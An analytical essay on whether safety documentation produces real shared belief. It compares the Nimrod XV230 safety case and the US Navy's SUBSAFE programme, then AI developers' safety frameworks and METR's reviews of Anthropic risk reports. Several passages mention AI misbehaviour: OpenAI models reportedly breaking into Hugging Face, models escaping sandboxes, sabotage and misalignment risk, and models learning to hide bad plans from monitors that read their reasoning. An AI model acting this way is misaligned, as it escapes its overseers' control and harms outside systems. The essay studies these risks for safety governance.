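On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot air duct. The manufacturers had created this danger by fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the duct system in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about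 1989.

Between 2001 and 2005, three organisations had prepared and approved a safety case for the Nimrod.

| Who | Role | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Wrote the first two phases | Left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team | Commissioned the case and completed it | Signed off BAE's work without reading the reports carefully |
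| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports |
| Crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base | Flew and maintained the aircraft | Took no part, and very few knew that the case existed |

BAE had listed the fire hazard from the duct as Hazard H73 but left it open and unclassified. The ministry's team later labelled it "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. This is convincing, even allowing for hindsight, because the purpose of the exercise was to find such hazards and BAE had already given this one a number. BAE replied that nobody would ever finally determine the cause, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is true of where the fuel came from,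 but the same duct ignited it in every scenario that Haddon-Cave considered possible.

In agreeing that the Nimrod was safe, the ministry and QinetiQ relied on BAE, which had not finished the work, much as people in an information cascade repeat the first announcement. The signatures alone suggested that all three organisations had reached this view independently. Some BAE managers knew how much was missing, but the ministry and QinetiQ did not, and the handover meetings gave their representatives a false sense of security.

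People shared a belief that the Nimrod was safe before anyone wrote its safety case. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a matter of filling in forms. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a fleet with a 1 in 30 chance of a catastrophic fire each year would still have a 36 per cent chance of getting through 30 years without one. The RAF had also flown the aircraft with permanent refuelling equipment for only about half of that time, and had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s. Preparing the safety case was an opportunity to notice these problems, but the people who did it started by assuming the conclusion they were supposed to test.

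### Are safety cases worth having?

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, listed a dozen faults of military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them at great length, partly to justify their invoices. The cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure but not whether the argument was sound. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. One expert told him that safety cases written by outside consultants were "completely ineffective". A report Cullen had commissioned suggested that employees who help to write a safety case feel it is theirs and become more committed to its arguments.

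Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. He wanted the armed forces to write short ones themselves, with the people who fly and repair the equipment playing a major part. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but the new name was one of the four it rejected, as the UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records. (The MAA is the Military Aviation Authority, which the government set up after the review.)

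Nancy Leveson doubts that better practice would be enough. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) explains that one of her main objections is confirmation bias, in which people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. This bias, which fits the Nimrod case well, would undo much of the benefit of putting the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, wrote that some industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates, and gave offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, singles out this statement as the reason the paper attracted so much attention. Offshore drilling would probably be more dangerous than most industries however it was regulated, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of safety cases.

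Neither side has much data. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in one of the main centres of research on safety cases, found very little research on whether the method improves safety, and called the evidence for its value poor (*Safety Cases*, 2020). Most of that evidence consists of interviews with practitioners and accounts of successful projects. Habli and colleagues point out that safety cases almost certainly have some effect, because they use money and time that engineers could have spent on other safety work. The useful question is therefore whether safety cases improve safety more than that other work would, and hardly anyone has studied it.

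### SUBSAFE and the loss of the *Thresher*

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, also produces a lot of paperwork. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. Investigators think that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. During the submarine's last shipyard stay, inspectors had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints, on condition that this did not delay the work, and found 14 per cent substandard. At that rate more than 400 joints would have been substandard, but the Navy sent the *Thresher* to sea.

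The Navy set up SUBSAFE less than two months later. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told a congressional committee that the programme covers only keeping water out of a submarine and bringing it back to the surface if water gets in. Within those limits, the Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", such as signed records of welds and pressure tests. Without that evidence, the Navy will not certify the work, however good it is. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* adds that the evidence must be verifiable, and that SUBSAFE does not use probabilistic risk assessments because people usually cannot verify them.

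The Navy also divides authority among three independent groups. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, but may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. A safety office audits both. Representatives of all three are present when a manager submits a submarine for certification, and any of them can stop the process until the others have resolved a problem. The official who grants the certificate must also check that everyone agrees and discuss any dissenting opinions.

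Every year, staff at the Navy's engineering command have to attend training about the *Thresher*. They watch a video and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, with a reminder that people were dying as it happened. Everyone knows the training is compulsory, so its lesson is close to common knowledge. The training encourages the belief that any submarine could sink, even a certified one. People in the programme call this attitude "chronic uneasiness". It is nearly the opposite of "safe anyway", and people can share it without agreeing on how likely an accident is.

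### What SUBSAFE's record can show

Sullivan counted 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, while *Engineering a Safer World* counts 15. Since then the Navy has lost one, the *Scorpion*, in 1968. It was not SUBSAFE-certified, so Kroll and colleagues are wrong to describe it as covered by the programme. The Navy had postponed the required inspections to get it back to sea sooner. The delay may not have caused the sinking, because one of the submarine's own torpedoes most likely exploded, and Sullivan said that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command, no certified submarine has sunk.

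How impressive this is depends on the comparison period. The dates in Leveson's book show that only three of the earlier losses, including the *Thresher*, came after 1944. The table assumes that losses are independent and occur at a constant rate. It includes the *Scorpion* because the earlier figures also cover every submarine.

| Earlier rate of loss | Losses expected, June 1963 to October 2003 | Chance of one or none |
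|---|---|---|
| 1915 to 1963: one every three years | 13.5 | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 1945 to April 1963: three losses | 6.6 | 1% |
| 1945 to April 1963, leaving out the *Thresher* | 4.4 | 6% |

One could argue for leaving out the *Thresher*, because the Navy started the programme in response to that loss, and a period that ends with a disaster will tend to look worse than average. The rate of loss very probably fell after 1963, but it seems to have been falling already.

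The record cannot show which part of SUBSAFE, if any, prevented further losses. After the *Thresher* sank, the Navy redesigned the system that blows water out of a submarine's ballast tanks in an emergency, and let crews close critical valves from a central panel. Those changes might have prevented further losses even without the annual training. Nuclear submarines also replaced diesel ones over the same years. Leveson offers her explanations of the programme's success as hypotheses, and Sullivan was in charge of the technical requirements of the programme he described.

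Sullivan also gave evidence that a good safety record can hide a decline. In the mid-1980s, after about twenty years without the loss of a certified submarine, the Navy reviewed the programme and found an unacceptable level of complacency. People had begun to treat its standards as goals instead of requirements. Anyone who judged SUBSAFE by its losses would have missed the problem, but auditors noticed it because they were checking the work itself.

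The contrast with the Nimrod suggests that the response to missing evidence matters. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards open and the safety case was still accepted, whereas a missing weld record stops a submarine's certification. But two cases cannot prove this, particularly two chosen because one ended in disaster and the other had not. SUBSAFE also had an easier task in one respect, because its staff record evidence as they build each submarine, while BAE had to write a case for an aircraft designed in the 1960s.

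### Why documents can mislead or be ignored

Sociologists and engineers have proposed three explanations of how safety paperwork comes apart from safety. They differ mainly in whom the document reassures.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many of their formal rules and structures because outsiders expect them to. Following such rules to the letter could get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the rules separate from the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. A decoupled safety case reassures a regulator or a customer but does not change what staff believe, because most of them never see it, as was the case with the crews at RAF Kinloss.

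In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke called plans for disasters that nobody knows how to control "fantasy documents". Before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, for example, the oil industry had detailed plans for cleaning up an enormous spill at sea, although nobody had ever managed to do it. Such plans make an uncertainty look like a manageable risk. Their main purpose is to persuade the public that experts are in control, though the planners may persuade themselves as well. BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico, which the US government had approved before the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster, listed walruses among the animals at risk, and since no walruses live in the Gulf, neither BP nor the government can have read that page very carefully.

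In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give people unwarranted assurance. They find it in everyday safety work as well as in the history of accidents. Engineers may carry out an analysis in good faith and feel more confident afterwards, even though the analysis could not have revealed a problem if there had been one.

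Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a serious flaw, and that a review approves 98 per cent of sound systems but also 96 per cent of flawed ones. Approval should lower the chance of a flaw only to 9.8 per cent. If staff believe that the review catches half of all flawed systems, they will lower their estimate to about 5 per cent. After five independent approvals of this kind, they would put the chance at about 0.4 per cent, when it should be about 9 per cent. A survey would then find close agreement among the staff who trusted the reviews, even though their shared estimate was far too low.

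The Nimrod safety case shows both decoupling and probative blindness. The ministry and QinetiQ were unlikely to find a problem when they signed it off, because neither had read the reports properly. The safety case is a poor example of a fantasy document, because engineers could have dealt with the fire hazard if they had taken it seriously. None of the three theories covers BAE's decision to conceal how many hazards remained open, which is closer to the kind of deception that Lackey discusses.

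SUBSAFE's rule about evidence protects well against decoupling, because auditors compare the records with the actual submarine. It protects less well against probative blindness, because a signed weld record shows that somebody followed the requirements, but not that the requirements are right. If the Navy's engineers were wrong about how a material ages, as Boeing's were about the skin of the 737, the hull could fail even with every record in order.

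### Is AI repeating symbolic compliance?

Kroll and colleagues argue that the AI industry is repeating these mistakes. Drawing on Meyer and Rowan, they use the term "symbolic compliance" for adopting the appearance of safety, for instance through voluntary codes, without changing how the business works. They compare this to employers who produce the minimum paperwork needed to show that they have a policy against sexual harassment. They also warn against treating documentation as a "talisman", as if its existence proved that a safety process is working.

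AI researchers have proposed many standard forms for documenting datasets and models. Kroll and colleagues point out that few studies have examined whether these forms help people communicate about risk or make systems safer. They think documents can be crucial when staff use them to work through designs, releases and incidents, but are of little use when someone fills them in afterwards only to meet a requirement.

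This warning is plausible, but the evidence offered for it comes from other industries and does not measure how AI developers use their documents. The lack of studies doesn't show whether the documents are symbolic or effective. The warning would be easier to assess if developers disclosed how often a document had led them to delay or change a release. It may also apply to some practices more than others, since the same company can treat a dataset form as a chore and take a pre-release test very seriously.

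Kroll and colleagues are also sceptical of appointing an official critic. In experiments, a devil's advocate has little effect when the rest of the group knows the dissent is only a role. A critic also needs independence, information and some power over the decision. SUBSAFE's safety office has all three. QinetiQ had at least formal independence but did not use it.

A useful positive example comes from the software industry. Engineers who keep large online services running often work with an "error budget", an amount of failure that managers agree to tolerate in advance. If a service has to be available 99.9 per cent of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the team stops releasing new features until it is reliable again. Managers can usually overrule this, but doing so is deliberately awkward and they have to account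 for it afterwards. The engineers and managers may still disagree about how risky the next release is, but the rule works because they agreed beforehand on what would make them stop.

It also works because failures of this kind are frequent, easy to count and rarely disastrous. A monthly allowance would not work for catastrophes, because a company cannot wait for them to happen before it acts. It would have to choose earlier warning signs, such as a failed test or a model getting out of its sandbox, and decide what it must do about each one before anyone is under pressure to meet a release date. AI developers' safety frameworks are attempts to do this.

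## Can the safety frameworks of AI developers produce shared belief?

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and had reached its ninth version by July 2026. OpenAI's main framework has been in its second version since April 2025, and Google DeepMind released the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. All three companies describe a dangerous capability, test their models for it, write up the results, ask colleagues to criticise the write-up, and send it to executives for a decision, in roughly that order. Different people contribute what they know at each step, and several steps can be completed without anyone believing the result.

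### From threshold to sign-off

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for four dangers: models that help people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons, models that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new ones, models in a position to sabotage important work, and models that automate research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and also sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels.

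Thresholds are difficult to define. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose AI tools double what the researchers achieve, but easy ideas are running out, and without the tools progress would have slowed to half its old speed. Overall progress then stays the same. Employees who agreed on these facts could still have disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that such a case does not count, which gave employees a shared answer but no new information about the models.

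OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how a company can act on a test result before it is sure what the result means. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that recent tests and expert assessments had led the company to conclude, the night before, that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. OpenAI then required monitoring whenever Astra used software tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the company now believed the model met the Critical threshold. For the 25 days in between, OpenAI treated Astra as Critical when choosing precautions but did not yet say it believed this. Employees who doubted that Astra was Critical had to take the same precautions as everyone else.

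Specialists in different dangers may not see one another's results. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work by subject. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but says it has separate research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI, who all report to the head of safety. Constantin concludes that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. If that is right, the head of safety and the Safety Advisory Group have to combine the separate findings.

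At Anthropic, specialists draft a risk report every three to six months. They have to ask colleagues for criticism, particularly of weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft and the criticism and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. Then they send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

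OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the safeguards that its Safety Advisory Group recommends. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's thresholds, staff write a safety case, and an internal governance body has to find the safety case adequate before the company releases the model.

| Step | Whose knowledge enters | Who has to believe or accept the result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A few specialists in each danger | Executives, and at Anthropic the board, have to accept the definition |
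| Test | Evaluation staff and some outside experts | Decision-makers may only have to accept that they cannot rule the danger out |
| Report | The authors and whoever answers their questions | The authors ought to believe it |
| Internal review | Colleagues who respond | Nobody, since reviewers are free to disagree |
| Sign-off | Executives, who rely mostly on the report and the criticism | The executives have to accept it as a basis for acting |
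| Board | Directors, who rely on what the executives send them | Usually nobody at Anthropic, where the board mostly receives the decision |

On Tuomela's account, the two people who approve an Anthropic risk report are operative members, so their approval makes the report's conclusion the company's view. On Lackey's account, we would also need to know what they privately think, but under Anthropic's policy they only have to judge whether the assessment is adequate.

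### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they make sure their staff carry it out. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time. A court applying this exception to a risk report would have to decide whose good faith counted, because the people who wrote the report might have been sincere while an executive who approved it was not.

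The Act protects employees who report a serious danger, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to report, update them every month, and share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter. A recruiter or salesperson who reported such a danger would have to rely on more general laws.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, monitoring that work and checking it independently. They also agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". One sign of such a culture listed in the code is that anonymous surveys find staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to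 raise them and understand the company's framework. Such a survey would measure something close to safety climate, not what staff think of the latest risk report.

Both American companies have a separate document for complying with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on who is responsible for managing risk. OpenAI (2026) published it in May 2026 and explained that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, that this document contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. If he is right, a regulator could not enforce the part of the policy that matters most for accidents during testing and research.

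### What METR found when it asked

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would, on their own initiative, commit sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk very low but not fully negligible. Four people wrote the report, and Evan Hubinger and one other person reviewed it inside the company.

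METR, one of the groups that later investigated the Hugging Face incident, reviewed the drafts and agreed with the conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how one of Anthropic's answers changed. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for reasoning about deception and similar behaviour. A model penalised for writing down a bad plan may learn to carry it out without writing it down, and monitors that read the model's reasoning would then miss the plan.

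Anthropic first indicated that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This evidence was presumably already in the company's records or known to its staff, but it reached the people writing the report only after an outsider asked. The problem came up again in the company's August 2026 report, which discusses grading pressure on the models' reasoning, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

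METR also wanted to know whether Anthropic's employees believed what the company had told METR. It got permission to interview people who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistency between this employee's beliefs and the company's answers. The idea was excellent, but one interview is very little evidence. If one in five knowledgeable employees would have contradicted an answer, interviewing one at random would have missed the problem 80 per cent of the time, and interviewing ten would have missed it about 11 per cent of the time.

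The review changed the report. An earlier version of METR's comments listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. The comparison is rough, since some of the remaining issues were new, but Anthropic evidently corrected a good deal before publishing.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded in a risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. This conclusion relied heavily on a survey that asked 16 employees what they believed the model could do. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them.

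The missing answer mattered less than the size of the sample. Suppose the survey had been a random sample and all 15 people who answered a question had said no. If 18 per cent of their colleagues would have said yes, the chance of this result would have been about 5 per cent. A sixteenth "no" would have lowered that chance to 4 per cent. Asking staff is a reasonable way to collect distributed knowledge about a model, since they use it every day for different work. But 16 people cannot represent a large company, particularly if they have discussed the model with one another.

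METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Its own tests of the model, and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a whole field of research, had persuaded it. That winter METR also reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. It agreed that this risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident in the conclusion because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic and METR therefore shared a conclusion but had different grounds for it. If Anthropic's own staff reasoned as METR did, the report may have played no part in convincing them.

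### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the company's models as of 15 July, raised the estimated risk of serious harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The company had changed its view only slightly, and employees who preferred one label could probably accept the other.

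Labels like these leave a lot of room for disagreement. A main claim in the August report is that severe misalignment, present throughout a model's behaviour and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims each give a different reason why it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", such as experience with earlier models or the results of alignment tests. Suppose two of these reasons would each reduce an even chance to 20 per cent, and the other two to 33 per cent. Together they would reduce it to about 1.5 per cent if all four are independent, but only to 20 per cent if they all reflect the same evidence. Two employees could therefore accept every supporting claim and still give estimates that differ by a factor of 13.

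The report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, so many employees have probably read only the summary. It also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model may well notice gaps in an argument, but its opinion on whether models like itself are trustworthy is weak evidence.

METR reviewed the misalignment part in October, working only from the internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do much harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would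 detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read different versions of the report could therefore reasonably disagree about its conclusion.

The research part of the report produced a sharper disagreement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By then METR had seen much more internal data and interviewed staff. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The doubling in Anthropic's policy uses a different baseline,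 the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without much help from AI.

Anthropic's researchers had no settled view of their own to compare with METR's. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) notes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. A threshold requires a company to answer yes or no to a question that its experts would rather answer with a range.

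Few outsiders can judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping it from Anthropic's own staff, who are among the few people able to spot a mistake in it.

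### Can a framework change what people believe?

Frameworks give people a common vocabulary. Before frameworks existed, two employees arguing about whether a model was "dangerous" might have had different events in mind, as people who publicly estimate the odds of disaster still do. Employees can now argue about whether a model could replace a scarce weapons specialist, which tests can partly settle. Shared terms also let outsiders compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together.

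A written claim also gives staff something definite to dispute. Anthropic's statement about training pressure was wrong, or at least unsupported, but METR could discover this only because the company had committed itself to an answer. A general assurance from an official that training had gone well would have been much harder to correct.

The best feature of Anthropic's procedure is probably that the company's leaders receive internal criticism along with the report. Before the *Challenger* launch, the manager of the shuttle programme received summaries that no longer mentioned the engineers' doubts. An Anthropic director should receive any such doubts that somebody wrote down. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. In 2025 Anthropic told METR that it had received no reports of breaches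 related to sabotage. This is mildly reassuring at best, because people who think a report is too optimistic may not regard that as a breach of policy.

None of this makes it likely that most employees hold the belief stated in a risk report. Very few people write these reports. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share the full version with all staff who had regular clearance. It now requires only that at least 200 employees see that version, which would be one in twenty at a company of 4,000, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is important to the assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. Employees who see only the redacted version have to take part of the argument on trust. The same kind of trust led the Ministry of Defence to approve a safety case for the Nimrod that it had not properly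 read.

Risk reports also cover only a small part of what people fear about AI, because they assess particular models over a few months and concentrate on a handful of dangers. Hubinger reviewed the 2025 report, which called the risk from two models very low. A year later, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. These views are consistent, since the second is mostly about models that nobody has built yet. Agreement about a risk report is therefore weak evidence of what staff expect in the long run.

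Companies can also change their frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with plans that it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Its reason is that the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes this change among its complaints. In 2025 the AI Lab Watch article *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged that OpenAI's new document was clearer than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because it seldom specified how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

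A company can reasonably revise a threshold as it learns more, but the timing of the change matters. Dunn's answer to Lackey was that a group cannot choose its beliefs to suit itself if its charter fixes the procedure in advance. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research on 8 July, a week before the date that its August report covers, when it must have had a fair idea of how fast its research was going. It published the change and its reasons, and the revision may well be an improvement. But a definition settled this late binds the company less than one written before it had any results.

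Probative blindness is a more basic difficulty. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right to doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, employees who became more confident after reading the August report were wrong to do so.

### Why David Robinson left OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. Yet in his essay in The Atlantic, which Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes, he urges readers to look beyond specific rules and laws and talk about culture.

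Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes Robinson attributing OpenAI's habit of fixing problems only once they emerge to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wanted AI companies to learn from experts in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. He also wanted new science to make sure that significantly more capable systems would choose safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds them. Robinson evidently thinks OpenAI is reckless even though, according to Mowshowitz, he is not especially worried about human extinction.

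OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It has done both. In August it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. But OpenAI made these decisions after its models had broken into Hugging Face, which is the pattern Robinson complained about. It also admitted in August that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework.

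The two sides disagree more about what counts as careful than about the facts. Robinson's evidence concerns attitudes, which he was well placed to observe but outsiders cannot check, while OpenAI's reply concerns actions. We also cannot infer from one resignation what the colleagues who stayed believe. But it does show that a company can keep publishing safety reports under the supervision of somebody who is coming to think it is not careful enough. Anyone who inferred Robinson's opinion of the company from the documents would have been wrong.

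Mowshowitz concludes that people determined to get round a rule will always manage it, so frameworks are hopeless without a culture that respects their purpose. He thinks Anthropic's technical staff largely have such a culture but much of the rest of the company does not. This is his impression from conversations, and others might have formed a different one. Asking staff systematically would give better evidence.

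### Asking staff before and after a risk report

An outside group such as METR could ask a random sample of a developer's employees for anonymous estimates of risk before and after a risk report circulates. The sample should include salespeople and data centre engineers as well as safety researchers. They might estimate the chance that a company model gets out of a test environment and into someone else's systems within six months, and the chance that a model covered by the report contributes to a catastrophe. They should answer in numbers, since people who say "low" may have very different probabilities in mind.

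Employees' estimates could also change because they hear news or talk to one another, so comparing estimates from before and after the report could mislead. The company could send the report to a random half of the sample, wait two weeks, and run the second survey just before sending the report to the other half. With 100 people in each half, and estimates that typically vary by a factor of ten in either direction, the company could usually detect the report's effect if it raised or lowered the typical estimate by a factor of about two and a half.

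The survey should also ask people to guess what their colleagues answered and to give the main reason for their own estimate. The guesses would reveal any pluralistic ignorance, and the reasons would show whether people who agree do so on compatible grounds, as Lackey's account requires.

| Among people who read the report first | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Estimates move closer together, and people cite the report's evidence | The report produced some shared belief |
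| Estimates move closer together, but people cite only the company's conclusion | They deferred to the authors |
| Estimates stay the same, but guesses about colleagues improve | People learned who disagrees with them, and kept their own views |
| Nothing changes | Staff may follow the report, but it did not persuade them |
| Estimates move further apart | The report contained new facts that people weigh differently |

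A report could lead staff to agree on something false, so one question is about an event that will either happen or not within six months. After several reports, the company could check whether people who had read a report forecast better than people who had not. It could not do this for catastrophes, but a report that made staff worse at predicting small accidents would be unlikely to help them predict large ones.

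Companies will worry that a file of employees' estimates of the risk of disaster could leak, or that lawyers could demand it in a case like the one Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed in November. The outside group could hold the individual answers and publish only the medians and the spread, though a court might still ask for more. Low response rates would also be a serious problem, so employees would need time at work to answer and a good reason to trust the anonymity.

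This would take little extra work for a company that already surveys its staff anonymously, as the European code encourages. Anthropic could start even more simply by comparing employees who receive its unredacted reports with those who receive the redacted version. The two groups probably differed beforehand, so a gap between them would prove little about the effect of the reports. But the company would still learn whether the people who have seen all the evidence are more worried than everyone else.
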